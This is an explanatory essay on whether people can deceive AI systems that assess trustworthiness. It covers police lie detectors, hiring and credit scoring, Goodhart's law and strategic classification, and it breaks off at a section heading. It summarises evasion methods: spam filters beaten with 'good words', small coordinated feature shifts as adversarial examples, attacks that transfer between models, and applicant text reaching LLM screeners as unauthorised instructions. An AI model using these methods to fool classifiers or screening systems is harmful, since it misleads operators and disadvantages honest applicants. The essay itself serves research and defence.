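# Whether people can learn to deceive AI systems that assess trustworthiness

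## What it means for a machine to judge trustworthiness, and to be deceived

A trust-assessing system is software that produces a score or a decision about whether to trust a person or a statement they have made. Police forces, employers, lenders and online services have used such software, usually to sort more cases than their staff could read closely. In 2018, Spanish police adopted VeriPol, a program that estimates from the text of a robbery report whether the robbery happened. Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* (2018) announced a nationwide roll-out. The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024, according to a ministry's reply to an information request, reported in Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025).

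A person deceives such a system by getting it to rate them as more trustworthy than they are. "Deceived" here means only that someone caused a wrong output on purpose, since software of this kind holds no beliefs that could be false. Many wrong outputs occur without anyone trying to cause them, and these matter too because they set the level of error that a deceiver adds to.

### Trustworthiness, and the cues that stand in for it

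The usual account of trustworthiness comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Earlier writers had attributed this willingness to anywhere from one to ten characteristics of the trusted party, but three kept recurring. Competence, which the paper calls ability, is skill in a particular domain, so a company may trust an engineer with the calculations but not with an important customer. Benevolence is goodwill towards the truster beyond any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

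Each of these can vary independently of the others. Mayer and colleagues imagine a potential mentor who has a good reputation and great ability but no particular attachment to the junior employee. The junior might well not tell this mentor about a mistake. Mayer and colleagues also treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, which suits software that produces a score.

Their model uses *perceived* competence, benevolence and integrity. Nobody can observe another person's honesty directly, so people infer it from past conduct, third-party reports, and whether words match deeds. Each of these is a cue, meaning anything observable that serves as evidence of trustworthiness, such as the amount of detail in a story or a record of repaid loans. A manager who works beside someone for a year keeps collecting new cues, and Mayer and colleagues expected evidence of benevolence in particular to arrive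 late, as the relationship develops. Most trust-assessing software has to produce its score from one form, one recording or one block of text per person.

### What the systems look at

Text lie detectors take a written or transcribed statement and estimate the chance that it is false. Many rely on the idea that people give more perceptual and contextual detail when they recount real memories than when they make something up. The signs VeriPol uses to detect false robbery reports fit that idea. Privacy International's *Lying again but this time to police* says that false reports tend to be shorter, dwell on the stolen property, and give little detail about the attacker. Programs of this type are more accurate than unaided human judges. Their average accuracy is 74.4 per cent, according to a recent meta-analysis cited in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and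 Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026).

In a scored interview, the candidate answers set questions on video or in a chat window, and software rates the answers for qualities the employer wants, such as reliability. The ratings are based mostly on the candidate's words, though some products have also scored tone of voice and facial expression.

Lenders have long scored applicants on how they repaid earlier debts. Behavioural credit scoring extends this to people with little credit history by adding other data, such as when they pay the phone bill, how regularly they receive money, and what device they apply from. The lender wants to know both whether the borrower will be able to repay (competence) and whether they will choose to (integrity), but a single score does not separate the two.

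Identity checks are meant only to establish whether the person in front of the camera is the person on the passport. The software compares the two faces and looks for signs that the new image came from a live person rather than a photograph or a synthetic video. It measures none of the three parts of trustworthiness, but other scores depend on it because an impostor who passes the check benefits from a good record as much as its owner does.

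The newest kind is a general-purpose language model that someone asks in plain words for a decision about a person. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes recruiters using such models to evaluate, match and rank candidates, sometimes ad hoc and sometimes across a whole recruitment pipeline. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) had models decide on a loan or a babysitter's hours. Nobody needs to train the model on examples of honest and dishonest applicants first. But in hiring, as *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) explains, the employer's screening rules and the applicant's own material may both reach the model as ordinary language, so the model has to separate evidence about the applicant from instructions that the applicant had no authority to give. Even when a recruiter formally makes the decision, the screening can affect which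 applications get attention.

### From cues to a decision

Leaving the general-purpose language models aside, most of these systems rest on classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. The simplest sort of classifier turns each cue into a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_1$ might be the length of a robbery report and $x_2$ the number of details about the attacker. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the score $s$ is mostly high for truthful examples and low for deceptive ones. A further step converts $s$ to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the estimated probability that the statement is true.

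More recent text classifiers don't use a hand-made list of cues. Pfründer and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a ready-made neural network for reading text, on 4,542 statements with known labels. It then classified 78 per cent of another 505 statements correctly. The network works from the wording as a whole, and whatever cues it uses are spread across its internal weights, so neither its makers nor a liar can simply read off what they are. This is one reason it isn't clear how much the older experience with published criteria applies to these classifiers.

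To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold that separates what the system trusts from what it flags. Unless the scores perfectly distinguish honest people or statements from dishonest ones, every threshold produces errors, either false alarms, where the system flags an honest person or statement, or missed liars, where it trusts a dishonest one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Google's *Classification*, a lesson for software developers, recommends accepting more of whichever error does less harm.

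Since anyone can move the threshold, researchers usually measure a classifier by its AUC, or "area under the curve", which doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. The curve plots the share of liars caught against the share of honest people wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from one extreme to the other. The area under it equals the chance that the classifier ranks a random truthful case above a random deceptive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pfründer and colleagues' classifier reached 0.86.

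AUC depends only on how people's scores rank, so it can miss some effects of deception. If everyone, honest and dishonest alike, learned to write in a way that raised their scores by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but more liars would pass any fixed threshold.

### Gaming, improvement and attack

People change their behaviour when a score depends on it. Strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects respond to the decision rule, models this as a weighing of gain against cost. In the version that Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use, a person with cues $x$ picks the change $a$ that makes

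$$f(x+a) - c(a;x)$$

as large as possible. Here $f$ is the score and $c$ is the manipulation cost: what it costs the person, in money, effort or risk, to change the cues by that amount.

Some of these changes are good. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a student who studies to raise a test score and can end up knowing more. This is improvement, because the cues change as a result of a change in the quality behind them, whereas gaming changes only the cues.

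Telling the two apart can be surprisingly hard. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects (code that anyone may use and add to). Applicants notice, and contribute more. If writing such code makes people better engineers, this is improvement. If the link runs only the other way, with skilled people being more inclined to contribute, then the extra contributions raise the score and do nothing for the skill. The company's records could look the same in both cases: contributions and skill go together. Miller and colleagues accordingly define improvement by a "what if", as the average change in true quality that exposure to the rule brings about:

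$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after adapting}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

A rule encourages improvement if $I(f)$ is above zero and gaming otherwise. They prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is as hard as working out what causes what.

A good rule can also use cues that don't *cause* the quality, as one of their worked cases shows. For the student above, an exam mark is a result of knowledge and not a cause of it, but people still study for the exam as long as studying makes a high mark easier to get. What people do depends on the effort involved as well as the cues. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) goes further and drops the usual practice of sorting cues in advance into ones that people can improve and ones that they can only fake. In its model, people improve and fake at the same time, and where they fake depends on the classifier in use.

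People assessed by a lie detector can do almost nothing to change what it is judging, because adding detail to a robbery report doesn't affect whether the robbery happened. An honest victim who learns to write fuller reports is also gaming the system, strictly speaking, since the fuller report changes the cue but not the truth. But the system ends up right about that victim, so it hasn't been deceived. Borrowers and job applicants can either become more reliable or only look more reliable, and an outside observer can't tell which from a rising score alone.

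Computer security has its own terms for much the same behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker submits an adversarial example to a classifier that has already been trained. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although its real class stays the same. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the system's internals and black-box if not. A black-box attacker may only be able to submit inputs and see the results. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Witnesses and loan applicants seldom have access to the training data, but they control what they submit, so evasion is the attack relevant to them.

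### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for something and 500 of them are dishonest. The system catches 80 per cent of the dishonest applicants and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the honest ones. Now suppose the dishonest applicants learn to game the system, so that it catches only 40 per cent of them, while the honest applicants behave as before.

| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
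| Dishonest applicants flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Honest applicants flagged (false alarms) | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| All flags | 2,300 | 2,100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | under 10% |
| Dishonest applicants who pass | 100 | 300 |

Even before anyone tries to game the classifier, five in six of the applicants it flags are honest. This is because honest applicants outnumber dishonest ones nineteen to one, so even a classifier that isn't especially bad, with a modest error rate among the honest and a high catch rate among the dishonest, flags more honest people than dishonest ones.

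Gaming then triples the number of liars who pass, and the operator may not notice, because the total number of flags falls by less than a tenth, much as it would with a slightly more honest batch of applicants. An operator who does notice can move the threshold to catch 80 per cent of liars again, but this also flags more honest applicants. If the scores of honest and dishonest applicants follow two bell curves of equal width (a textbook assumption, and real scores may be messier), gaming has cut the AUC from about 0.88 to about 0.66. Restoring the old catch rate then means flagging about 60 per cent of honest applicants, or 5,700 people, even though their behaviour has not changed.

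This problem gets worse as dishonest people become rarer. The National Research Council did similar arithmetic in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) for the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. It imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed the test was more accurate than the research supported. With a threshold that catches most spies, 1,606 people fail, including 8 spies. If the threshold is set so that few innocent people fail, the total falls to 41, but 8 of the 10 spies pass, even though the test has classified more than 99.5 per cent of the employees correctly. Neither calculation accounts for spies who train to beat the test, and the Council warned in the same report that people can alter everything the polygraph measures by conscious effort.

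Opinions differ on how far people can deceive real systems. One view is that people will game any system whose criteria are known, because those who gain from a score will keep trying to change it as long as that is easy. Another is that the problem lies in the trained classifiers, which have weaknesses that deceivers can find even if nobody publishes the criteria. Some researchers reject both views and hold that designers can build systems that withstand gaming, for instance by relying on cues that are hard to fake. Some sceptics think the issue hardly matters, because the systems measure too little of anyone's trustworthiness to be worth deceiving. The disagreement depends on four questions, each with at least some experimental evidence: whether people know what the machine rewards, whether ordinary people can learn to get lies past it, whether keeping the criteria secret protects it, and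 who gains as deceivers and detectors adapt to each other.

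## The view that any judge with known criteria will be gamed

Many economists expect people to game any trust-assessing system whose criteria they know. Their reasons go back to 1971, when the British authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit. Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". According to a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), the oil shock and the property boom of those years would have upset any forecast, but the statistical relationships broke down most severely for the quantities that the authorities had picked as targets.

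This observation prompted Goodhart to make a remark at a 1975 conference in Sydney that is now known as Goodhart's law. According to the blog, he meant it as a throwaway joke. As Goodhart (2006) words it, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The blunter version that people usually quote, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Goodhart's own wording describes a tendency and doesn't specify how fast or how far the regularity collapses.

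Robert Lucas proposed a mechanism for this in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments were testing policies on statistical models of the economy, which used past data to estimate how spending, investment and wages respond to events. Lucas objected that these estimates summarise people's past decisions, which depended partly on what they expected to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, so people decide differently and the old estimates no longer describe their behaviour.

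One of his examples is household spending. Suppose people spend a fixed share $k$ of the income they expect to last, and ignore windfalls. A statistician who compares total income with spending will then measure a response of

$$k \cdot \frac{\text{Var(lasting income)}}{\text{Var(lasting income)} + \text{Var(windfalls)}}$$

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much something fluctuates. With $k$ at 0.9 and variances of 4 and 1, the measured response is 0.72, so it looks as though people spend 72p of each extra pound. A government that relies on this figure and starts handing out one-off payments will be disappointed. If the payments raise the variance of windfalls to 4, the measured response falls to 0.45. Nobody has cheated or even changed their habits of thought. The 0.72 was never a fact about people alone, since it also depended on the kind of income they were getting.

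Lucas concluded that a good record at short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. The same reasoning applies to classifiers. If the people in a classifier's held-back examples had no reason to care how it would label them, its accuracy on those examples doesn't show how accurate it will be once a loan depends on its output.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give an example from school admissions. Studies have found that the number of books in the parents' home is highly correlated with a child's success at school, so in theory an admissions classifier should use it. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the classifier uses this number can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

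*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) collects real examples of gaming from hospital report cards, pollution monitoring in China and fish vendors in Chile, among others. When a census included a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey, so as to look poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme, the manipulation came to the equivalent of 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. These examples show that gaming is common and can be expensive, but they can't establish that *every* judge with known criteria will be gamed, because researchers are more likely to write about the places where they found it.

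### When a cue can still separate people

The economists' case has an exception, which Michael Spence worked out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can see an applicant's schooling but not their productivity. In his simplest example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Getting $y$ units of schooling costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones, who find it easier, only $y/2$. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

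Getting the schooling raises any worker's wage by 1, but it costs a less productive worker $y^*$ and a more productive worker $y^*/2$. It is therefore worth it for less productive workers only if $y^*$ is below 1, and for more productive workers only if $y^*$ is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly, even though everyone knows the rule. If schooling cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them, because both would have the same reason to meet it.

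So publishing the criteria is harmless as long as the untrustworthy would lose more by producing the cue than they would gain by being trusted, and the trustworthy would lose less. Some cues plausibly meet this condition. Hardt and colleagues studied spam on a Brazilian social network, where a spammer whose message links to malicious software can look more innocent by removing the link, but then the message no longer does what the spammer wanted. An honest user gives up nothing by leaving such a link out. The amount of detail in a robbery report is a less promising cue. A real victim can supply detail from memory, while a liar has to invent it and risks contradicting themselves, but a fluent liar may find this only slightly harder.

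The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to trust in *Trust in Signs* (2001). Someone who judges trustworthiness by cues, which they call signs, must also decide whether to trust the signs. An untrustworthy person who would benefit from being trusted has a motive to mimic whatever signs the truster relies on. The truster therefore has to consider who else could produce the sign and how hard that would be, as well as how often it goes with honesty.

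Gambetta and Heather Hamill applied the theory to taxi drivers in Belfast and New York in *Streetwise* (2005). Drivers in both cities risked robbery or worse and had to decide within moments whether to let a stranger into the car. They judged passengers by appearance, age, sex, manner and destination, and many used conversation to learn more. Some of these signs are much easier to fake than others. A young robber can put on a suit more easily than he can pass for an old woman. The study is good evidence that people worry about mimicry when their safety depends on judging strangers correctly. It is weaker evidence of how often mimics succeed, because it relies on interviews and observation. Drivers also have an advantage over most software because they can ask another question when something seems wrong.

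### The game, with numbers

Strategic classification models this as a game with two moves. In Hardt and colleagues' version, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. A player called Contestant, who knows the classifier, may then spend money or effort to alter the input. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their *original* features, while Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much. Because Jury moves first and can't change the classifier afterward, its best plan is to work out how people will respond to each possible classifier and pick the one that will be most accurate after they have responded.

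Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, and the judge wants to approve exactly the people whose true score is 6 or more. Being approved is worth 1 to each applicant, and each point added to the score costs 0.5. Nobody will pay more than 1 for something worth 1, so nobody will move more than 2 points. If the judge publishes a threshold of 6, everyone with a true score of 4 or more can reach it and pass. (Someone at exactly 4 breaks even, and the example assumes that such people go ahead.)

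The judge can fix this by raising the threshold to 8. People with a true score of 6 or more can still get there, and people below 6 can't do it at a price worth paying. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, give the general formula. If $c(x)$ is the cost of reaching a score of $x$ from zero and $\tau$ is the true score the judge cares about, the threshold to publish is

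$$\sigma = c^{-1}(c(\tau) + 1)$$

$\sigma$ is the highest score that someone starting at $\tau$ would find worth reaching. Here $c(x) = 0.5x$, so $\sigma$ is 8.

The judge in this example knows the cost of a point, the value of approval and the true score that matters. Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result even when it has to learn the true rule from labelled examples, if the costs have a simple structure. For example, going from 50 books to 100 should cost the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting near the best result is computationally intractable in general. Their theory therefore doesn't support the strongest form of the pessimistic view, that publishing a rule makes it useless. They wrote the paper partly in the hope that published classifiers could perform about as well as secret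 ones.

### Who pays for the stricter threshold

With the threshold at 8, the judge makes no mistakes, but an honest applicant with a true score of 7 has to spend 0.5 to look like an 8. Under the old threshold, this applicant would have passed without doing anything. An applicant with a true score of exactly 6 has to spend the whole value of the approval.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost the social burden and defines it as the least that each person who deserves to be accepted must spend to get accepted, averaged over all such people. The table applies this to 1,000 applicants whose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so that 400 deserve approval. The table gives spending in units of the value of one approval.

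| Published threshold | Undeserving who pass | Deserving who fail | Spent by the undeserving | Spent by the deserving | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.56 |

The total wasted on moving scores is 100 in every row. Raising the threshold from 6 to 8 only shifts this spending from the undeserving to the deserving, who lose a quarter of what their approvals are worth. A threshold of 9 is worse for both the judge and the applicants. The social burden in that row includes what people between 6 and 7 would have to spend to be approved, even though they give up because it is more than approval is worth.

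Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off holds whenever looking better takes more effort the further a person goes and looking worse takes none. Any gain in accuracy over the threshold that ignores gaming then raises the social burden. They criticize earlier research for going straight to the most accurate rule, which is also the most burdensome one worth considering, and suggest choosing a rule between that one and the threshold that ignores gaming. Their example is an aid agency after a disaster. The people most in need may find it very hard to change how they look on paper, which argues for a low threshold, but false claims use up aid that others need. Such an agency might reasonably pick the row with 7.

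The burden also falls unevenly, partly because some groups start with lower scores even when they are equally deserving. Milli and colleagues imagine an employer who treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness. Careful applicants who aren't native speakers make such errors too, so they begin further from the threshold. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Assuming a fixed cost per point, Milli and colleagues calculated that the gap between the two groups' costs widened as the threshold rose. Because the cost is assumed, this exercise shows how a lender's precautions could hurt Black borrowers more, but doesn't measure how much they do.

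### When gaming is cheaper for some

Another reason is that the same change can be harder for some people than for others. Hu and colleagues point out that richer families can more easily afford preparation courses for the SAT, the American college admissions test. They ask what a judge should do if one group can raise its scores more easily but the judge has to apply the same rule to everyone.

Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants (group A) still pay 0.5 per point, the other half (group B) pay 1, and true scores are spread evenly in both groups. Members of A can raise their scores by 2 points and members of B by only 1. A threshold of 8 is right for A, but it rejects the 50 members of B whose true scores are between 6 and 7. Lowering it to 7 corrects this but admits 50 undeserving members of A, whose true scores are between 5 and 6. At 7.5, the judge wrongly rejects 25 members of B and wrongly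 admits 25 members of A.

Every sensible threshold lies between 7 and 8, so undeserving people get in only from the group that can game the score more easily, and deserving people are shut out only from the other group. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds whatever weights the judge gives to the two kinds of mistake. It also holds for scores built from many cues if the effort needed to change each cue is proportional to the size of the change. This can happen even when the judge is unprejudiced and well informed.

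Hu and colleagues found that subsidizing group B's costs, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the judge. The numbers above can reproduce this effect. Suppose the judge considers it worse to reject a deserving person than to approve an undeserving one, and so sets the threshold at 7. A subsidy then lowers B's cost to 0.5 per point. Both groups can now move 2 points, so the judge raises the threshold to 8 and makes no mistakes. Group A loses because 50 of its members no longer pass and others have to pay more. Nobody in group B gains, since the same people pass as before, and someone with a true score of 7, who used to pay nothing, now pays 0.5 even with the subsidy.

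### Do people respond as the model assumes?

The model predicts that scores will pile up at the threshold. If everyone moves exactly as far as they need to, a judge with a threshold of 8 will see 200 people with a score of exactly 8 and nobody between 6 and 8. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, checked this prediction against published data and mostly didn't find the pile-up. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 was smooth around 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants stood to gain customers by posting fake reviews.

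New York's high school exit exams showed a jump in the number of scores at the pass mark because teachers were raising pupils' marks over the line during grading. The jump disappeared after the grading rules changed in 2012. The teachers knew exactly where the line was and had complete control over the mark, while few loan applicants have either advantage.

Some people may have been gaming the score even though the curves are smooth. Lenders use different cut-offs and consider other things besides the score, which would blur any pile-up. The curves would also be smooth if people aimed for a threshold and missed by varying amounts. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model of this kind, in which each person responds to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. The data are evidence against the assumption that people respond with perfect precision, which the remedy of raising the threshold depends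 on.

Raising the threshold to offset gaming works only if honest people game too. An applicant with a true score of 7 who doesn't know about the threshold, or finds gaming distasteful, fails when it is raised to 8. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this over-defence: the judge guards against manipulation that never happens and rejects qualified people as a result. They derive it from psychological findings such as people's tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which can deter them from gaming the judge even when it would be worthwhile. They also describe the opposite failure, under-defence, in which people who overrate their chances or dread rejection game more than a calculating person would, and some undeserving people pass even the raised threshold.

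The worked example with a single group of 1,000 gives a rough idea of how much this matters when only some of those who would benefit from moving do so, in equal proportion among the deserving and the undeserving. If exactly half move, a threshold of 6 lets in 100 undeserving people and a threshold of 8 keeps out 100 deserving ones. If fewer than half move, the judge makes the fewest mistakes by leaving the threshold at 6. A judge who raises it to 8 because they expect everyone to game the system could easily do more harm than the gaming would have done.

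### When the response is improvement

The argument so far assumes that people who change their scores don't change the quality the scores are meant to measure. Milli and colleagues state this assumption and accept that the burden on deserving people might be tolerable if the rule also led others to become deserving. Some defenders of published criteria go further and say that the purpose of criteria is to encourage such improvement, just as an exam gets students to study.

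Whether the reply works depends on how much effort faking and improving each take. Suppose faking a point takes 0.5 units of effort, and truly earning one by becoming more reliable takes 0.4. With the threshold at 6, everyone who starts at 3.5 or above will improve to a true 6, and all 650 people who pass will deserve to. Raising the threshold to 8 as a precaution would then be a mistake, because the 200 people who start between 3.5 and 5.5 would find the new target too much effort and stay as they were. If earning a point takes 0.8 units, people will fake it instead, unless they value the improvement for its own sake. Someone who gets 0.4 units of benefit from each point of real reliability faces a net effort of only 0.4, less than the 0.5 needed to fake it, and will choose to improve.

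The reply therefore holds only if people can do something that raises both the score and the quality behind it, and if doing so is easier for them overall than raising the score alone. The same test can meet these conditions for one person and not for another. Hu and colleagues treat SAT coaching as pure gaming, though they acknowledge that the courses also teach some of the material. Studying may be the easiest way to a higher mark for a student with a good school and no money for a coach, but it may not be for a student who has one. A borrower can improve by paying bills on time or game the score by opening extra credit lines, which Milli and colleagues report that even creditworthy Americans do. A lender who wants more borrowers to pay on time has to make opening extra credit lines less rewarding. The reply doesn't help police who screen robbery reports, because the people filing them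 have no underlying quality to improve.

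## The view that trained classifiers have weaknesses deceivers can find

The economists' argument assumes that people know what the system rewards, but many computer-security researchers think people can deceive it without knowing this. A classifier learns any pattern that separates the classes in its training examples, even one that has little to do with what it is meant to measure, and an attacker can find some of these patterns by experiment. The evidence comes mostly from spam filters, image classifiers and game-playing programs, so how far it applies to lies and loan applications depends on how similar they are to those cases.

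### Spam filters and innocent words

Spammers were among the first to attack classifiers on a large scale. The usual filter of the early 2000s, called naive Bayes, learned from labelled email how common each word was in spam and in legitimate mail. Apart from a constant, its score for a new message was

$$\sum_i \log\frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

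and it blocked the message if the score was above a threshold. A word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the score by 2.3. A spam message 9 points over the threshold will therefore get through if the sender adds four such words. The advertisement hasn't changed, and a human reader would still recognise it as spam.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game in which both sides weigh gains against losses. In their simplest version, the spammer gains 20 units from each message that gets through and loses 1 unit for each added word. The spammer therefore adds at most 20 words, starting with those that lower the score most. They tested this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, which included 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of these before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer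 could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter designed for this attack. For each innocent-looking message, it estimates the probability that a spammer produced it by disguising another message. The new filter missed only 93 spam messages when the spammer added words, and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. It also blocked no legitimate mail in the added-words test, where the ordinary filter had blocked two messages. This is because a spammer would have disguised any obvious spam, so a message that still looks like spam is probably innocent. These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the filter's designer has correctly predicted what the spammer will do.

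A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, asked how much a spammer could do with less information. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers had already been padding their messages with them, which had made such words a sign of spam. Words that are common in ordinary English but comparatively rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer could find them without any access to the filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed even fewer words.

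| What the spammer can do | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public text | 112 | 149 |
| Send 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The second filter in the table, maximum entropy, missed 31 per cent less spam in ordinary use. But it gave some words very large weights, so a spammer with test access could beat it more easily. Anyone comparing the two filters on ordinary mail would have chosen the one that was easier to attack. The same could happen to a police force that picks a lie detector by its accuracy on statements from volunteers. A false claimant, however, can't file 3,000 robbery reports to see which ones the police believe, so the first row of the table is the most relevant to that case. The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often on disguised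 spam.

### Small changes that add up

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that image classifiers can be fooled by changes that people can hardly see, unlike the words that spammers add. For every image they tried, on every network, Szegedy and colleagues found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. Random noise was much less effective. One classifier still got 51 per cent of handwritten digits right when they had so much noise added that a person could barely read them, but it got none right after changes about a sixteenth as large that were chosen to fool it.

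A common guess at the time was that deep networks were so irregular that their errors lay scattered among the right answers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a much simpler explanation, which applies even to classifiers that only add up weighted features. Suppose such a classifier uses 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes every feature by 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by

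$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$$

Changing one feature by 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.001, but changing all 1,000 features in the same way, each in the direction that raises the score, can move it by a full point. If honest statements typically score half a point above the threshold and lies half a point below, that is enough to make a typical lie score like a typical honest statement. With only 10 features, the same changes would move the score by 0.01. Random changes of 0.1 do little harm because they mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03 with 1,000 features.

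Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It normally got 1.6 per cent of them wrong. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction increased the error most, it got 99 per cent wrong, although people could still read the digits. The same method made a deeper network misclassify 89.4 per cent of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

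The arithmetic is exact for linear classifiers, but it doesn't fully explain deep networks. These are made of many linear pieces, and Goodfellow and colleagues' account assumes that a small change stays within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the path from an image to its altered version crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does.

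Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked instead at what the network had learned. They took photographs from ten classes and altered each one imperceptibly so that a network put it in a randomly chosen class. They then labelled each photograph with that class. Almost all the labels look wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these photographs classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that go with each class in ordinary photographs, even though people can't see them. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They help to classify ordinary data, but a small deliberate change can reverse them. The researchers accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

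Similarly, the innocent words that spammers add to spam were more common in legitimate mail, so using them made filters more accurate until spammers started adding them. A lie detector trained only for accuracy will likewise use any habit of wording that is more common in the true statements it was trained on, whether or not that habit has anything to do with remembering.

### Why an attack on one classifier works on another

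An attacker needs the classifier's weights to calculate the most damaging change, and a loan applicant doesn't have them. The usual workaround is to calculate the change on a substitute classifier and hope that it also fools the real one, an effect researchers call transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues found in their first experiments that attacks can transfer between networks. They altered images of digits to fool each of two similar networks, then showed them to the other. One network got 6.6 per cent of these digits wrong and the other got 20.3 per cent wrong, whereas stronger random noise caused no errors in either. Goodfellow and colleagues later averaged the answers of twelve networks, hoping that their individual quirks would cancel out. An attack designed for only one of the twelve still made the average wrong on 87.9 per cent of digits.

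This is probably because classifiers trained for the same task on similar data rely on the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with their mislabelled photographs, this time using alterations computed on a single network. The types of network that learned most from these photographs were also the ones fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports the same relationship in small artificial networks. Attacks transferred 98 per cent of the time between networks that had arranged their internal features in much the same way, but only 5 per cent of the time when the training data did little to determine the arrangement.

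An attacker with only one attempt, though, can't rely on transfer. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular altered image would fool a classifier the attacker hadn't seen. They thought others had often overstated the practical danger.

### Printed glasses and a game of Go

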